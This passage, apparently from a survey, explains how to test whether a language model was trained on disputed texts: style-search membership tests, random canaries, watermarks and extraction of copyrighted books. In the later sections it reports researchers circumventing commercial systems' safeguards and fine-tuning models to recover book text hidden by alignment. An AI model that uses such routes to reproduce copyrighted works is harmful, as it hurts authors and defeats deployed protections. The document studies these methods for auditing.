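The search starts with 23 styles, including lyrics, news reports, recipes, interviews and sermons. Rewriting every article in every style would take a lot of computation, so the tester first uses a second language model to rewrite a few opening sentences in each style. The tester then gives these openings to the suspect model and measures its confidence as the average probability of its most likely next token. A model trained on encyclopedia entries rewritten as lyrics should continue an opening in that style with high confidence.

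The tester keeps the five styles with the highest confidence, rewrites all the disputed and comparison articles in each, and runs an ordinary test such as ReCall. The tester then takes the style that separates the two sets most widely into a second stage.

That stage fills in the details of the style, since "lyrical" might mean rhymed couplets or florid prose. The tester gives the suspect model the first sentence of a rewritten article and lets it continue. If the continuation is more florid than the tester's own version, the second model proposes a change to the rewriting instructions. The tester keeps the change only if it widens the gap between the disputed and comparison articles.

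The results below are averages over surrogates in all 23 styles, with Wikipedia articles and Pythia-6.9B as the suspect model.

| Test | AUC | True positives at 5% false positives | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCall, original articles | 64.7% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| ReCall, after the search | 76.2% | 25.3% | 10.6% |
| Loss, original articles | 63.7% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Loss, after the search | 76.6% | 26.2% | 11.2% |
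| Min-K%, original articles | 63.5% | 11.8% | 0.1% |
| Min-K%, after the search | 75.1% | 25.1% | 9.6% |

For the 1,000 works, with false positives held at 1%, ReCall recovers from finding essentially none of the 100 used works to finding about 11. It still falsely accuses 9 others, so about half of its accusations are wrong.

The search can help even when it picks the wrong style. When the surrogates were news reports, it chose a list of frequently asked questions, and the average AUC still rose from 0.793 to 0.904. When they were sports reports, it chose an editorial, and the AUC rose by less. When they were mock research papers, it chose an interview, and the AUC barely rose, from 0.525 to 0.546. The benefit seems to come from moving the queries roughly towards the training text.

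The method also worked when the developer and the tester used different language models. With DeepSeek-V3 writing the surrogates and GPT-4o helping the tester, the loss test improved from 0.650 to 0.808. The method did less well on text rewritten by people. On rude sentences that human annotators had made polite, it improved the loss test from 0.687 to 0.751 but made ReCall worse, from 0.649 to 0.566. Li and colleagues suspect that polite phrases are so common in ordinary text that sentences used in training and those not used became equally easy to continue.

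Hacker News discussions gave the weakest results. When Li and colleagues rewrote them in styles outside the list of 23, the search raised ReCall's AUC from 53.9% to 61.6%. But at a 5% false positive rate, ReCall's true positive rate rose only from 9.9% to 10.7%, and the loss test's from 6.3% to 8.7%, so the higher AUC barely helped a tester who has to avoid false accusations. On Wikipedia, with the same outside styles and false positive rate, ReCall's true positive rate rose from 5.6% to 23.2%.

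### Whether the search biases the test

Li and colleagues choose the rewriting that best separates the disputed articles from the comparison articles, then report how well it separates those same articles. Because a rewriting can separate them by luck, this procedure would make almost any test seem better than it is.

With 100 articles on each side, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.04 in either direction. If a search tried fifteen unrelated rewritings on a model with no trace of the articles, its best AUC would be around 0.57 on average. Real rewritings all start from the same articles, so their scores are correlated and the inflation should be smaller. This inflation can't explain an AUC of 0.76, but it could account for part of the rise from 0.647.

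The search does not appear to have been exploiting noise. In the negative control, which used a model that had not trained on the material in any form, the AUC after the search was between 0.44 and 0.50 for all four tests on both the arXiv and Wikipedia datasets. Exploiting noise should have pushed at least some of those scores above 0.5.

But the control covers only one model and includes no true positive rates at false positive rates of 5% or 1%, the figures an accusation would rely on. Those rates are also much more sensitive to individual articles than the AUC is. With 100 comparison articles, a false positive rate of 1% means that one article scores above the threshold, so a single odd article can greatly change the result.

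The 5% false positive rate applies to individual articles after the search has finished. An accused developer would want to know how often the whole procedure, including the search, finds laundering where none took place, and two clean datasets can't establish that.

One standard statistical remedy is to choose the rewriting using half of the articles and score only the other half. This removes the bias but makes the AUC less precise, because with 50 articles on each side its chance variation grows to about 0.06.

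The tester could also shuffle the labels by mixing the disputed and comparison articles together and dividing them at random, then run the entire search on the random division and record the best score. After 99 such runs, the tester can see whether the real division scores higher than nearly all of the random ones. Li and colleagues put the cost of a typical search at about $10 in model fees and a little over eight hours, so 99 runs would cost roughly $1,000, or a tenth of that with a cheaper model, which is a small expense for a lawsuit. The test works only if the disputed and comparison articles were alike to begin with, apart from any use in training.

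Neither remedy helps if the developer has prepared the training data to mislead the test. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) considered a looser definition of membership that also counts close paraphrases of training texts, so training on a close paraphrase makes the original a member too. They showed that even under this definition, someone who controls the training set can poison it, meaning alter it so that a test gives the wrong answer about a chosen text. In their experiments, poisoning pushed existing tests well below random guessing. They also derived a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to poisoning, so a more accurate test does not by itself solve the problem.

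## False accusations and what a sound proof of training requires

Researchers could report the false positive rates in the last section because they had trained the models themselves and knew which texts they had used. A rights holder in a dispute doesn't know which texts the developer used. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that without this knowledge, nobody can say how often a test would wrongly implicate an innocent developer, even if the test did well in experiments.

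### A comparison nobody can run

Suppose a model has a suspiciously low loss on a newspaper article. That counts as evidence only if a model that hadn't trained on the article would rarely show the same thing. Zhang, Das and colleagues make this precise by imagining that the developer has collected the article and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. If the coin says delete, the developer is innocent, and the false positive rate is

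FPR = Pr[score(*f*, *x*) passes the threshold | *f* trained without *x*]

where *x* is the article and *f* is the model. The probability covers all the models that training without the article might have produced, since training has random elements such as the starting weights. To estimate it, an accuser would train many models without the article and count how many of them the test flags. Researchers do this with small image classifiers. With a commercial model, the accuser knows neither the rest of the training data nor the training procedure, and couldn't afford a single training run.

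Most researchers therefore keep the one model they have and vary the text. They run the test on texts the model can't have seen and count how many it flags. Zhang, Das and colleagues use an invented case to show that this can give the wrong answer. In it, a model trained without the article has a loss of 0 on the article half the time and 1 the other half, while its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A tester who flags any loss below 0.5 finds no false positives among the other unseen texts, yet the chance of falsely accusing the developer over this article is 50%. An accuser with a single model can't rule out a milder version of this case.

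The unseen texts also have to resemble the disputed one. The obvious source is material published after the developer stopped collecting data, but newer articles mention newer events, so a test may pick up the difference in date instead of whether the model was trained on the text. Comparing works published just before that date with works published just after it reduces this problem, but it leaves older works untested. The developer's stated date may also be wrong, or the developer may have last copied the website a year earlier, in which case none of the tested works were in the training data.

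An author could instead compare how well the model predicts the published work and drafts that nobody else has seen. Zhang, Das and colleagues object with a hypothetical in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then trains a model only on pages such as Wikipedia's, with every excerpt of the books removed. The model will still predict the published text more easily than the Leo Osborne version, because the internet is full of pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require changing the name on all those pages and retraining the model.

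### Tests that never query a model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much these differences matter. They tried to separate the texts used in training from the unused ones in eight benchmarks for membership inference, without querying any model. On all eight, crude methods such as looking for dates or counting words beat the best published test that did query a model. Four of the results follow.

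| Benchmark | How the unused texts differ | False positive rate | True positives, best published test | True positives, blind test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | Date from 2023 or later, against before 2017 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Joined the site later | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all dates | All from the month after collection ended | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
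| arXiv papers, adjacent months | One month newer | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, checking whether an article mentioned any date from 2023 onwards caught 52.3% of the texts used in training, and a classifier that looked only at vocabulary caught the rest. The Gutenberg books all came from the same decades, but the site had at some point changed its link endings from ".htm" to ".html". Das and colleagues caught 16.6% of the used books even when they ignored the formatting. The arXiv comparison across adjacent months was meant to remove such differences and nearly did, but papers from March 2023 were still about 25 times as likely as February's to contain terms such as "GPT-4".

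A test that scores well on such a benchmark may be detecting only the age of a text, not whether the model was trained on it. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers randomly split one pool of data into used and unused parts. The fine-tuning experiments by Ertan and colleagues avoid this problem, since their vocabulary-only control scored near chance. But Zhang, Das and colleagues add that even a clean experiment establishes the false positive rate only for the model and texts it used. A rights holder needs the rate for somebody else's model.

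### Close relatives of a training text

A test with a low average error rate can also err often on works like the disputed one. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which an auditor shows a judge a list of flagged images and proof that the test rarely errs. The accused developer then finds close lookalikes that everyone agrees the model never trained on, and asks the judge to run the test on those.

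Rezaei and Liu tried this on image classifiers. One test had a false positive rate of 0.02% on the auditor's images, but nearly 8% on similar images from another public collection. When they slightly altered images that weren't used in training so that the classifier processed them much like the flagged ones, the false positive rate of some tests rose several thousandfold. They concluded that the tests could show that a model had learned from some group of similar images, but not which image it had learned from.

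Forensic scientists have faced the same problem. Rezaei and Liu cite studies in which firearm examiners' false match rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% when the candidates did not always include the gun that fired the bullet.

These were small classifiers, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. The mechanism still matters for laundering because a surrogate closely resembles the original. A test loose enough to flag a newspaper's article when the developer trained on a rewrite of it may also flag the article when the developer trained on a rival paper's account of the same event. To tell these cases apart, the accuser would need comparison texts on the same subject by independent authors, and for many works there won't be enough of them.

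### Limiting the share of wrong accusations

A rights holder with a large catalogue has to decide which works to name in a complaint. The relevant error rate is the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong. In the last section's example of 1,000 works, a test with a false positive rate of only 1% led to 15 accusations, 9 of them wrong.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, limit this share with a set of *n* comparison items that the model didn't train on. For each disputed item, they count how many comparison items look at least as much like training data, then compute

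*p* = (1 + count) / (*n* + 1)

If the disputed item was also unused, and nothing else distinguishes it from the comparison items, it is equally likely to take any rank among them, so *p* is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. To test *m* works while keeping the false discovery rate at or below α, the tester can use the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the *p*-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most α*k*/*m*, and names the works with the *k* smallest values.

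With 1,000 works and a limit of 5%, naming 40 of them requires the fortieth smallest *p* to be at most 0.002. With *n* comparison works, *p* can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so at least 499 are needed. If the test is weak, it may not identify any works.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, and in one experiment with a limit of 15%, the actual rate was 14.5%. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its method also estimates how many of the disputed works the developer used, so it can name more works under the same limit. On WikiMIA, with a limit of 5%, its rate was 4.94%, while an earlier method reached 13.1%.

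Both guarantees assume that the comparison works come from the same population as the unused works under dispute. This assumption is easy to meet on WikiMIA, because all of its unused articles date from 2023 or later. In a lawsuit, the unused works in a publisher's catalogue would be as old as the used ones, but the works that the model certainly never saw would mostly be new. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest using private data or data from after the training cutoff for comparison, but either could differ from the catalogue in the ways that Das and colleagues exploited.

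### Proof by random draw

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: random canaries, watermarked text and extraction. The accuser chooses a canary at random, so nobody has to guess how an innocent developer's model would behave.

Suppose a newspaper makes a list of 1,000 random strings, picks number 618 at random, and hides that string in the code of a web page, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. The newspaper deposits the list and the number it picked with a third party. It also decides in advance to accuse a developer only if string 618 is among the ten that the suspect model predicts best. Years later, it measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

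If the developer never trained on the page, the model has no connection with the draw. However the model ranks the strings, at most ten of them can hold the top ten places, and the newspaper was equally likely to have drawn any of the 1,000. The chance of a false accusation is therefore at most 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, for a list of *N* strings and a cutoff at rank *k*,

FPR ≤ *k*/*N*

This holds for every model the developer might have trained without the page, so it also holds on average over all of them, and nobody has to train another model to check. It also covers the invented case above, because a model may favour one string for no good reason, but that would lead to a false accusation only if the newspaper had drawn the same string.

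If string 618 comes fourth, the chance that it would rank that high with an innocent model is at most 0.4%. With 1,000 strings, this chance can never fall below 0.1%, so a rights holder who wants stronger evidence needs a longer list, such as the billion possible nine-digit numbers.

The proof requires a uniform draw and a published string that does not influence anything else in the training data. A meaningless hidden string probably meets the second condition. But another site might copy the page, including its code, and a model could learn the string from that copy. The canary would then show that the newspaper's page reached the model, but not who took it.

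Zhang, Das and colleagues extend this reasoning to extraction, where the false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that doesn't show it was trained on that sequence, because there is only one likely continuation. A long, distinctive passage has so many plausible alternatives that a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. The rate is approximate because it treats all the alternatives as equally likely and nobody can count them exactly.

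The remaining kind of evidence is a text watermark. The author has a language model write or rephrase the text, using a secret random key that splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. A model trained on enough of this text also learns to favour them. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that testers can detect this preference when 5% of the training text is watermarked, a share that hardly any single rights holder could supply.

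### Testing a whole collection

Methods published since 2024 work with much smaller shares by testing a collection as a whole. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) produces several watermarked rephrasings of each document, each with a different random key. The author publishes one and keeps the others private. If a model trained on the published versions, its average loss should be lower on them than on the private ones. If it trained on none of them, its average loss on the two sets should be about the same.

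They tested this by training Pythia-1B on a further 6.7 billion tokens that included rephrased questions from four academic benchmarks. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the text. Membership tests on individual questions performed at chance. The test on the whole collection gave *p*-values (the probability of a result at least this strong from a model that hadn't trained on the material) between 0.0007 and 0.000007. In a similar run, the *p*-value was about 3 in a trillion for 500 paper abstracts and 0.002 for 44 blog posts. Twelve checks on material that the models hadn't trained on gave values from 0.07 to 0.73, about what a valid test should produce.

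However, the author has to publish a machine's rewording. Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to judge rephrasings of 40 of the researchers' own abstracts. The researchers preferred or accepted 28 of the rephrasings, wanted minor edits to 11 and wanted major edits to one.

In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025) generate ten paraphrases of each document and, instead of adding a watermark, publish one that is about as predictable to another model as the original. Later they compare how the suspect model and that other model score the two versions. With up to 500 documents from each of four sources and a model of 410 million parameters, their *p*-values ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹² down to 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰. STAMP's *p*-values on the same sources never fell below the 0.0001 threshold that Shetty and colleagues chose.

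In control tests on a model that hadn't trained on the documents, the method gave *p*-values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.59 and 0.003. A valid test would very rarely produce three values that low out of four, so the method seems to somewhat overstate the evidence against innocent models. This is probably because it uses a different model to stand in for the suspect model before training, which is a guess rather than a random draw. The strict threshold kept these controls from counting as accusations, but a judge still can't determine the real false positive rate from it.

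Pooling many documents averages out noise, but it also makes a result caused by a consistent bias look more certain. Rastogi and colleagues found one such bias in an earlier method that compared human originals with machine rephrasings. Models tend to prefer machine-written text whether or not they were trained on it, and a simple word-count classifier could tell the originals from the rephrasings with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five benchmarks.

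*RepoMark* (2025) applies the rank test to a whole code repository. The auditor ranks the published version of each marked file among *m* alternatives and adds up the ranks. No single file's rank is enough to prove training, but the total can be strong evidence. With 50 files and ten versions of each, a model that wasn't trained on the repository would give a total of around 275, an average rank of 5.5. Such a model would give a total of 220 or less, an average of 4.4, only about four times in 1,000.

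All these marks must be in place before publication, so they don't help with works already online. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, instead use random strings that are already there, such as shortened web addresses and the hashes developers use to identify files. Anyone can generate more strings of the same kind, so each existing string can serve as an unplanned canary. They compared each of 100 real strings per collection with 127 generated ones. For Pythia models and OLMo, another open model, every collection in the training data gave a *p*-value of 0.0031 or less, while collections outside it gave values from 0.066 to 0.96.

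The generated strings have to match exactly, because errors in upper and lower case alone were enough to cause false positives. The result for Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, is also hard to interpret. For the largest Pythia model, each membership test on its own scored almost exactly at chance, yet the combined method gave a *p*-value of 0.0001. The main results include no collection of Stack Exchange text left out of training, which would show whether the combined method was detecting something other than training.

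### When the developer filters or rewrites

None of the canary or watermark results above come from a developer who rewrote the marked text before training. Rewriting can easily remove a random string from a page's code, because the string adds nothing to the page's meaning. If string 618 disappears, the suspect model's ranking of the 1,000 strings doesn't depend on which one the newspaper used, so string 618 will rank in the top ten only 1% of the time. The guarantee against false accusations still holds, but the test can no longer detect that the developer trained on the page.

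Rossi and colleagues argue that developers can't easily filter out natural identifiers, such as hashes, because a heavily cleaned public dataset still contained tens of thousands of them. But the dataset's makers weren't trying to hide their sources. Whether hashes survive laundering probably depends on how the material is rewritten. The milder method that Ertan and colleagues used left code and citations unchanged, so a hash in a block of code might survive it. A method that rewrites the code would probably remove the hash.

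Watermarks in wording are also vulnerable to paraphrasing. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), after a small language model paraphrased watermarked text, detection fell to 34.9% for text from one model and 57.0% for text from another, with at most 1.1% of innocent paraphrases flagged. That test examined the paraphrased text directly, whereas a rights holder would have to detect whatever remained after a model had trained on the paraphrase along with a great deal of other text. In STAMP, the published and private versions differ only in wording, so a thorough rewrite would remove most of what the test compares.

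Weinberg (2026) reports in *SIGIL* that canaries keep an AUC of 0.864 even when the developer paraphrases everything. But Weinberg trained no models. The scores come from a formula that assumes how strong a trace training leaves, so the result can't show that a real model would retain one.

One of Weinberg's canaries relies on an idea still worth pursuing, which is that a distinctive claim can survive rewording because it is part of the meaning a launderer wants to keep. Rossi and colleagues came close to a sound version by replacing the numbers in school mathematics problems with random ones that still made the sums work. After fine-tuning a small model on 100 such problems, they could detect the training with a *p*-value of about 0.000002. A paraphrase that kept each problem solvable would need consistent numbers, but not necessarily the same ones.

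A publisher could likewise draw an invented detail at random, such as the house number of a fictional person, and apply the rank test to it. But this would mean publishing a small falsehood. Other sites might repeat it, which would violate the condition that the canary influences nothing else. The developer could also strip out names and numbers, as in Ertan and colleagues' harsher rewriting, though this can remove much of the text's training value.

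## What extracting a work from a model proves

Rights holders can try extraction on works already in print, which they can't do with canaries and watermarks. If a model reproduces a page of a novel that wasn't in the prompt, it almost certainly learned the words in training. But many extraction results are scores that combine a large number of shorter matches, and these scores are much harder to interpret.

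### How long a match has to be

The usual test gives the model 50 consecutive tokens from a text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, which is about 37 words. Length matters because a good language model can complete short phrases it has never seen, but coincidence can't plausibly explain a long match.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared how often OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, could complete text it had and hadn't trained on. They gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. When they asked for 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, compared with about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so ordinary prediction could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. When they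 asked for 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage whose text the model had probably seen after all. The estimate of a quarter is approximate because the unseen articles were newer than the others, a difference that distorted the results of many earlier tests.

The prompt can also supply the text that the model produces. Any capable model will repeat a sentence when told to, whether or not it trained on it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found a less obvious case when they tried a published method that searches for a short prompt to elicit a chosen text. The method made Llama 2 produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place long after the model was trained. They recommend running every extraction method on comparable text that the model can't have seen, and claiming memorisation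 only when the model produces the disputed text more readily. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calls this a negative control, because any extraction from the unseen text must be a false positive.

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. A tester who can see token probabilities doesn't need to keep trying. The chance of getting the exact continuation is the product

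*p* = *p*(*x*₅₁ | *x*₁…*x*₅₀) × *p*(*x*₅₂ | *x*₁…*x*₅₁) × … × *p*(*x*₁₀₀ | *x*₁…*x*₉₉)

If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, then *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the passage would appear about once in 200 attempts. If it gives each token a probability of 0.5, the passage would appear about once in a quadrillion attempts.

### Whole books from open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, moved this test along entire books, starting a new 100-token window every ten characters. They counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They could then compute how much of a book the model would give back:

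coverage = characters inside at least one extracted passage / characters in the book

The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked half of the books at random, and the rest included bestsellers and works by authors who were suing Meta. The table shows coverage for two books when the threshold for *p* is stricter than 0.1%. All three models had trained on both books.

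| Model | Book | *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 10% | *p* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

*Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, is closer to the typical case. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, had coverage below 2% for most books. Its extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, yet it had memorised nearly all of *1984*. A developer can therefore accurately quote the low average while an author accurately points to *1984*.

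Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel, starting from the first few words of the opening chapter. The copy had a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

The negative controls support these results. In four books from 2025, which Llama 3.1 can't have trained on, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. Apart from those, the most likely passage in one of the novels had a probability of around one in 10 quadrillion. The 0.1% threshold is therefore very conservative, and coverage understates how much a model has memorised.

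Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later estimated how far extraction understates memorisation. They set each book's threshold for memorisation using the probabilities of passages in a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 had not seen. For *The Hunger Games*, they used a later book in the series and removed its quotations from Poe's "The Raven", which were certainly in the training data. The most likely remaining passages in the newer books had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By these thresholds, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, it would take about seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹.

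A threshold from a single newer book has no known false positive rate. However, the estimate doesn't depend much on the exact threshold, because 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passes a threshold 100,000 times higher.

### Four commercial systems

Open models of this kind continue whatever text they receive. Commercial systems respond as assistants, refuse some requests and filter their output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems on 13 books in August and September 2025. They gave each system a sentence or two from the start of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the systems complied only after the researchers circumvented their safeguards.

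Commercial services gave the researchers no token probabilities, so they compared the output with the book directly. They joined matching stretches separated by small gaps and discarded everything shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matching words that remained, divided by the length of the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| System | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage, in words | Cost of generating the text |
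|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Each row shows the most successful run, on a book that Llama had also memorised. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, producing more than 94% of four books, two of which, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, are still under copyright in the United States.

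A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the system refused to continue. The researchers recovered more when they started again at the beginning of each chapter, so the 4.0% partly reflects refusals. They also used different settings for each system and warn against ranking the systems by these figures.

The 100-word minimum makes false positives very unlikely, but it also means an extraction score misses reworded copying, which is the kind a launderer would want. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* even though its output retold the opening scene with the same characters.

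### Text that alignment hides

To find out how much text a model's alignment suppresses, Liu and colleagues divided 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors into excerpts of a few hundred words and had a model write a detailed plot summary of each excerpt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books not used in the fine-tuning. The prompts contained no passages from the books, although some summaries repeated short phrases.

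The models wrote 100 versions of each excerpt. A word in the book counts as covered if any version contains it in a run of at least five words that match the book. Liu and colleagues removed matches that also appeared in the summary.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 7.36% of a book on average. After fine-tuning on other books by the same author, the three models averaged 35%. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on 32 other authors averaged 49%, probably higher because those authors' books included more bestsellers. Liu and colleagues give 85–90% as the top of the range, but GPT-4o covered 91.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

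They used several controls to find out what was producing the text. Fine-tuning on Murakami addressed the possibility that the models had simply learned the tested author's style. Five randomly chosen pairs of authors gave similar results. So did Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, when the researchers tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Stories written by a machine worked much less well on the same book:

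| Model | Coverage after synthetic stories | Coverage after Murakami | Longest passage after synthetic stories, in words | Longest passage after Murakami, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 72.3% | 18 | 425 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 70.8% | 64 | 326 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3% | 50.6% | 90 | 244 |

Liu and colleagues attribute this to pre-training. The models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels before, and the researchers think seeing such material again reactivates memories of other books. The synthetic stories had less effect because they were new to the models.

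The best evidence that alignment hides text comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its weights from before and after alignment. The pre-alignment version reached 92.0% coverage, with passages of up to 2,680 words. In the aligned version, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The same happened with two French novels, although the fine-tuning text was in English.

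### How much of the coverage is memorisation

In September 2026, Cooper, who had co-written the other extraction studies described here, published a critique of this experiment, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, because people involved in copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the experiment. Cooper (2026) accepts the passages of hundreds of words as genuine extraction but objects to the coverage score, which counts runs far shorter than the usual 37 words. A model that writes 100 versions of every excerpt produces about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so it has many opportunities to match a phrase like "two cups on the table" by chance.

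The summaries may also help the model reconstruct the original. In an example Cooper invents, a summary says that a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the imaginary book. The filter doesn't remove this match because no five-word run of it appears in the summary.

Cooper also complained that the paper did not report the length of the matches. A revised version does. In the experiments that fine-tuned on Murakami and tested other authors, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 48.5%, so about 3% of a typical book came out in runs of at least 50 words, and about 6% in runs of at least 20. The share that would meet the 37-word standard is between those two figures.

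The average conceals large differences between books. These are the five results with the largest share of coverage from long runs:

| Book | Model | Coverage | Share of the book in runs of 50 or more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
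| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |

At the other extreme, GPT-4o covered 25.4% of Han Kang's *Human Acts* without a run longer than 15 words. Cooper counted 24 such results among the 243 book-model combinations, with coverage of 20% to 51% and no run longer than 20 words.

The revised paper also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books cover 0.9% of each other on average. When the models wrote from summaries of one book and the researchers scored the output against an unrelated book, coverage averaged 11.1%. This leaves out the leakage that worries Cooper, because summaries of one book don't contain the names and events of another. The right control would be to run the whole procedure on books that came out after the models' training, which Liu and colleagues did not do. GPT-4o's 19.4% coverage after training on synthetic stories, with no run longer than 18 words,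 suggests that chance and leakage together could account for more than 11%, though some of that 19.4% may be memorisation.

Liu and colleagues found only near-zero correlations between how much a summary shared with its excerpt and how much text was extracted. But they used the longest matching run for each excerpt, so this is evidence only about the long passages, which Cooper already accepts. Better evidence against leakage is that the models often reproduced a different part of the book from the one in the summary. This was true of 39.9% of runs longer than 20 words with GPT-4o, 21.1% with Gemini and 14.3% with DeepSeek. One passage of *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries.

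The three models also covered much the same words in each book. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models trained on the same sources. But for short runs, leakage would also produce this overlap, because all three models received the same summaries.

The long passages are therefore sound evidence of memorisation, but the coverage percentages don't measure how much of a book a model has memorised. The true share could be much higher than the 3–6% in long runs, as the results for *The Da Vinci Code* suggest.

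### A way to launder and a way to audit

Extracting a book from a model hides a launderer's access to it only if the launderer doesn't need a copy to do the extraction, and Liu and colleagues needed each book to write the summaries. Cooper adds that the matching fragments are scattered through other text, possibly out of order, so only somebody with the book could pick them out. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o text for all 81 books cost at least $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Llama took a prompt of only a few words, but Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

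Someone who fine-tunes a model to imitate one novelist could get passages by another novelist from it and publish them without recognising them. A reader who sees only the published text couldn't tell whether this was an accident or laundering.

The disadvantages for a launderer matter much less to a rights holder, who already has the book and needs only a few long passages as evidence. The rights holder still has to be able to fine-tune the model, as OpenAI and Google allowed for the models in the study, and must keep the disputed work out of the fine-tuning data. A careful auditor would repeat the procedure on a similar book published after the model was trained, and count only long matching passages.

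### Where the words came from

A recited passage shows that the model trained on those words, but the words may not have come from the book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It gave high probabilities to text in four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including lines the book quotes from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably learned those lines elsewhere. Several models had also memorised the same well-known passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which appear on many websites.

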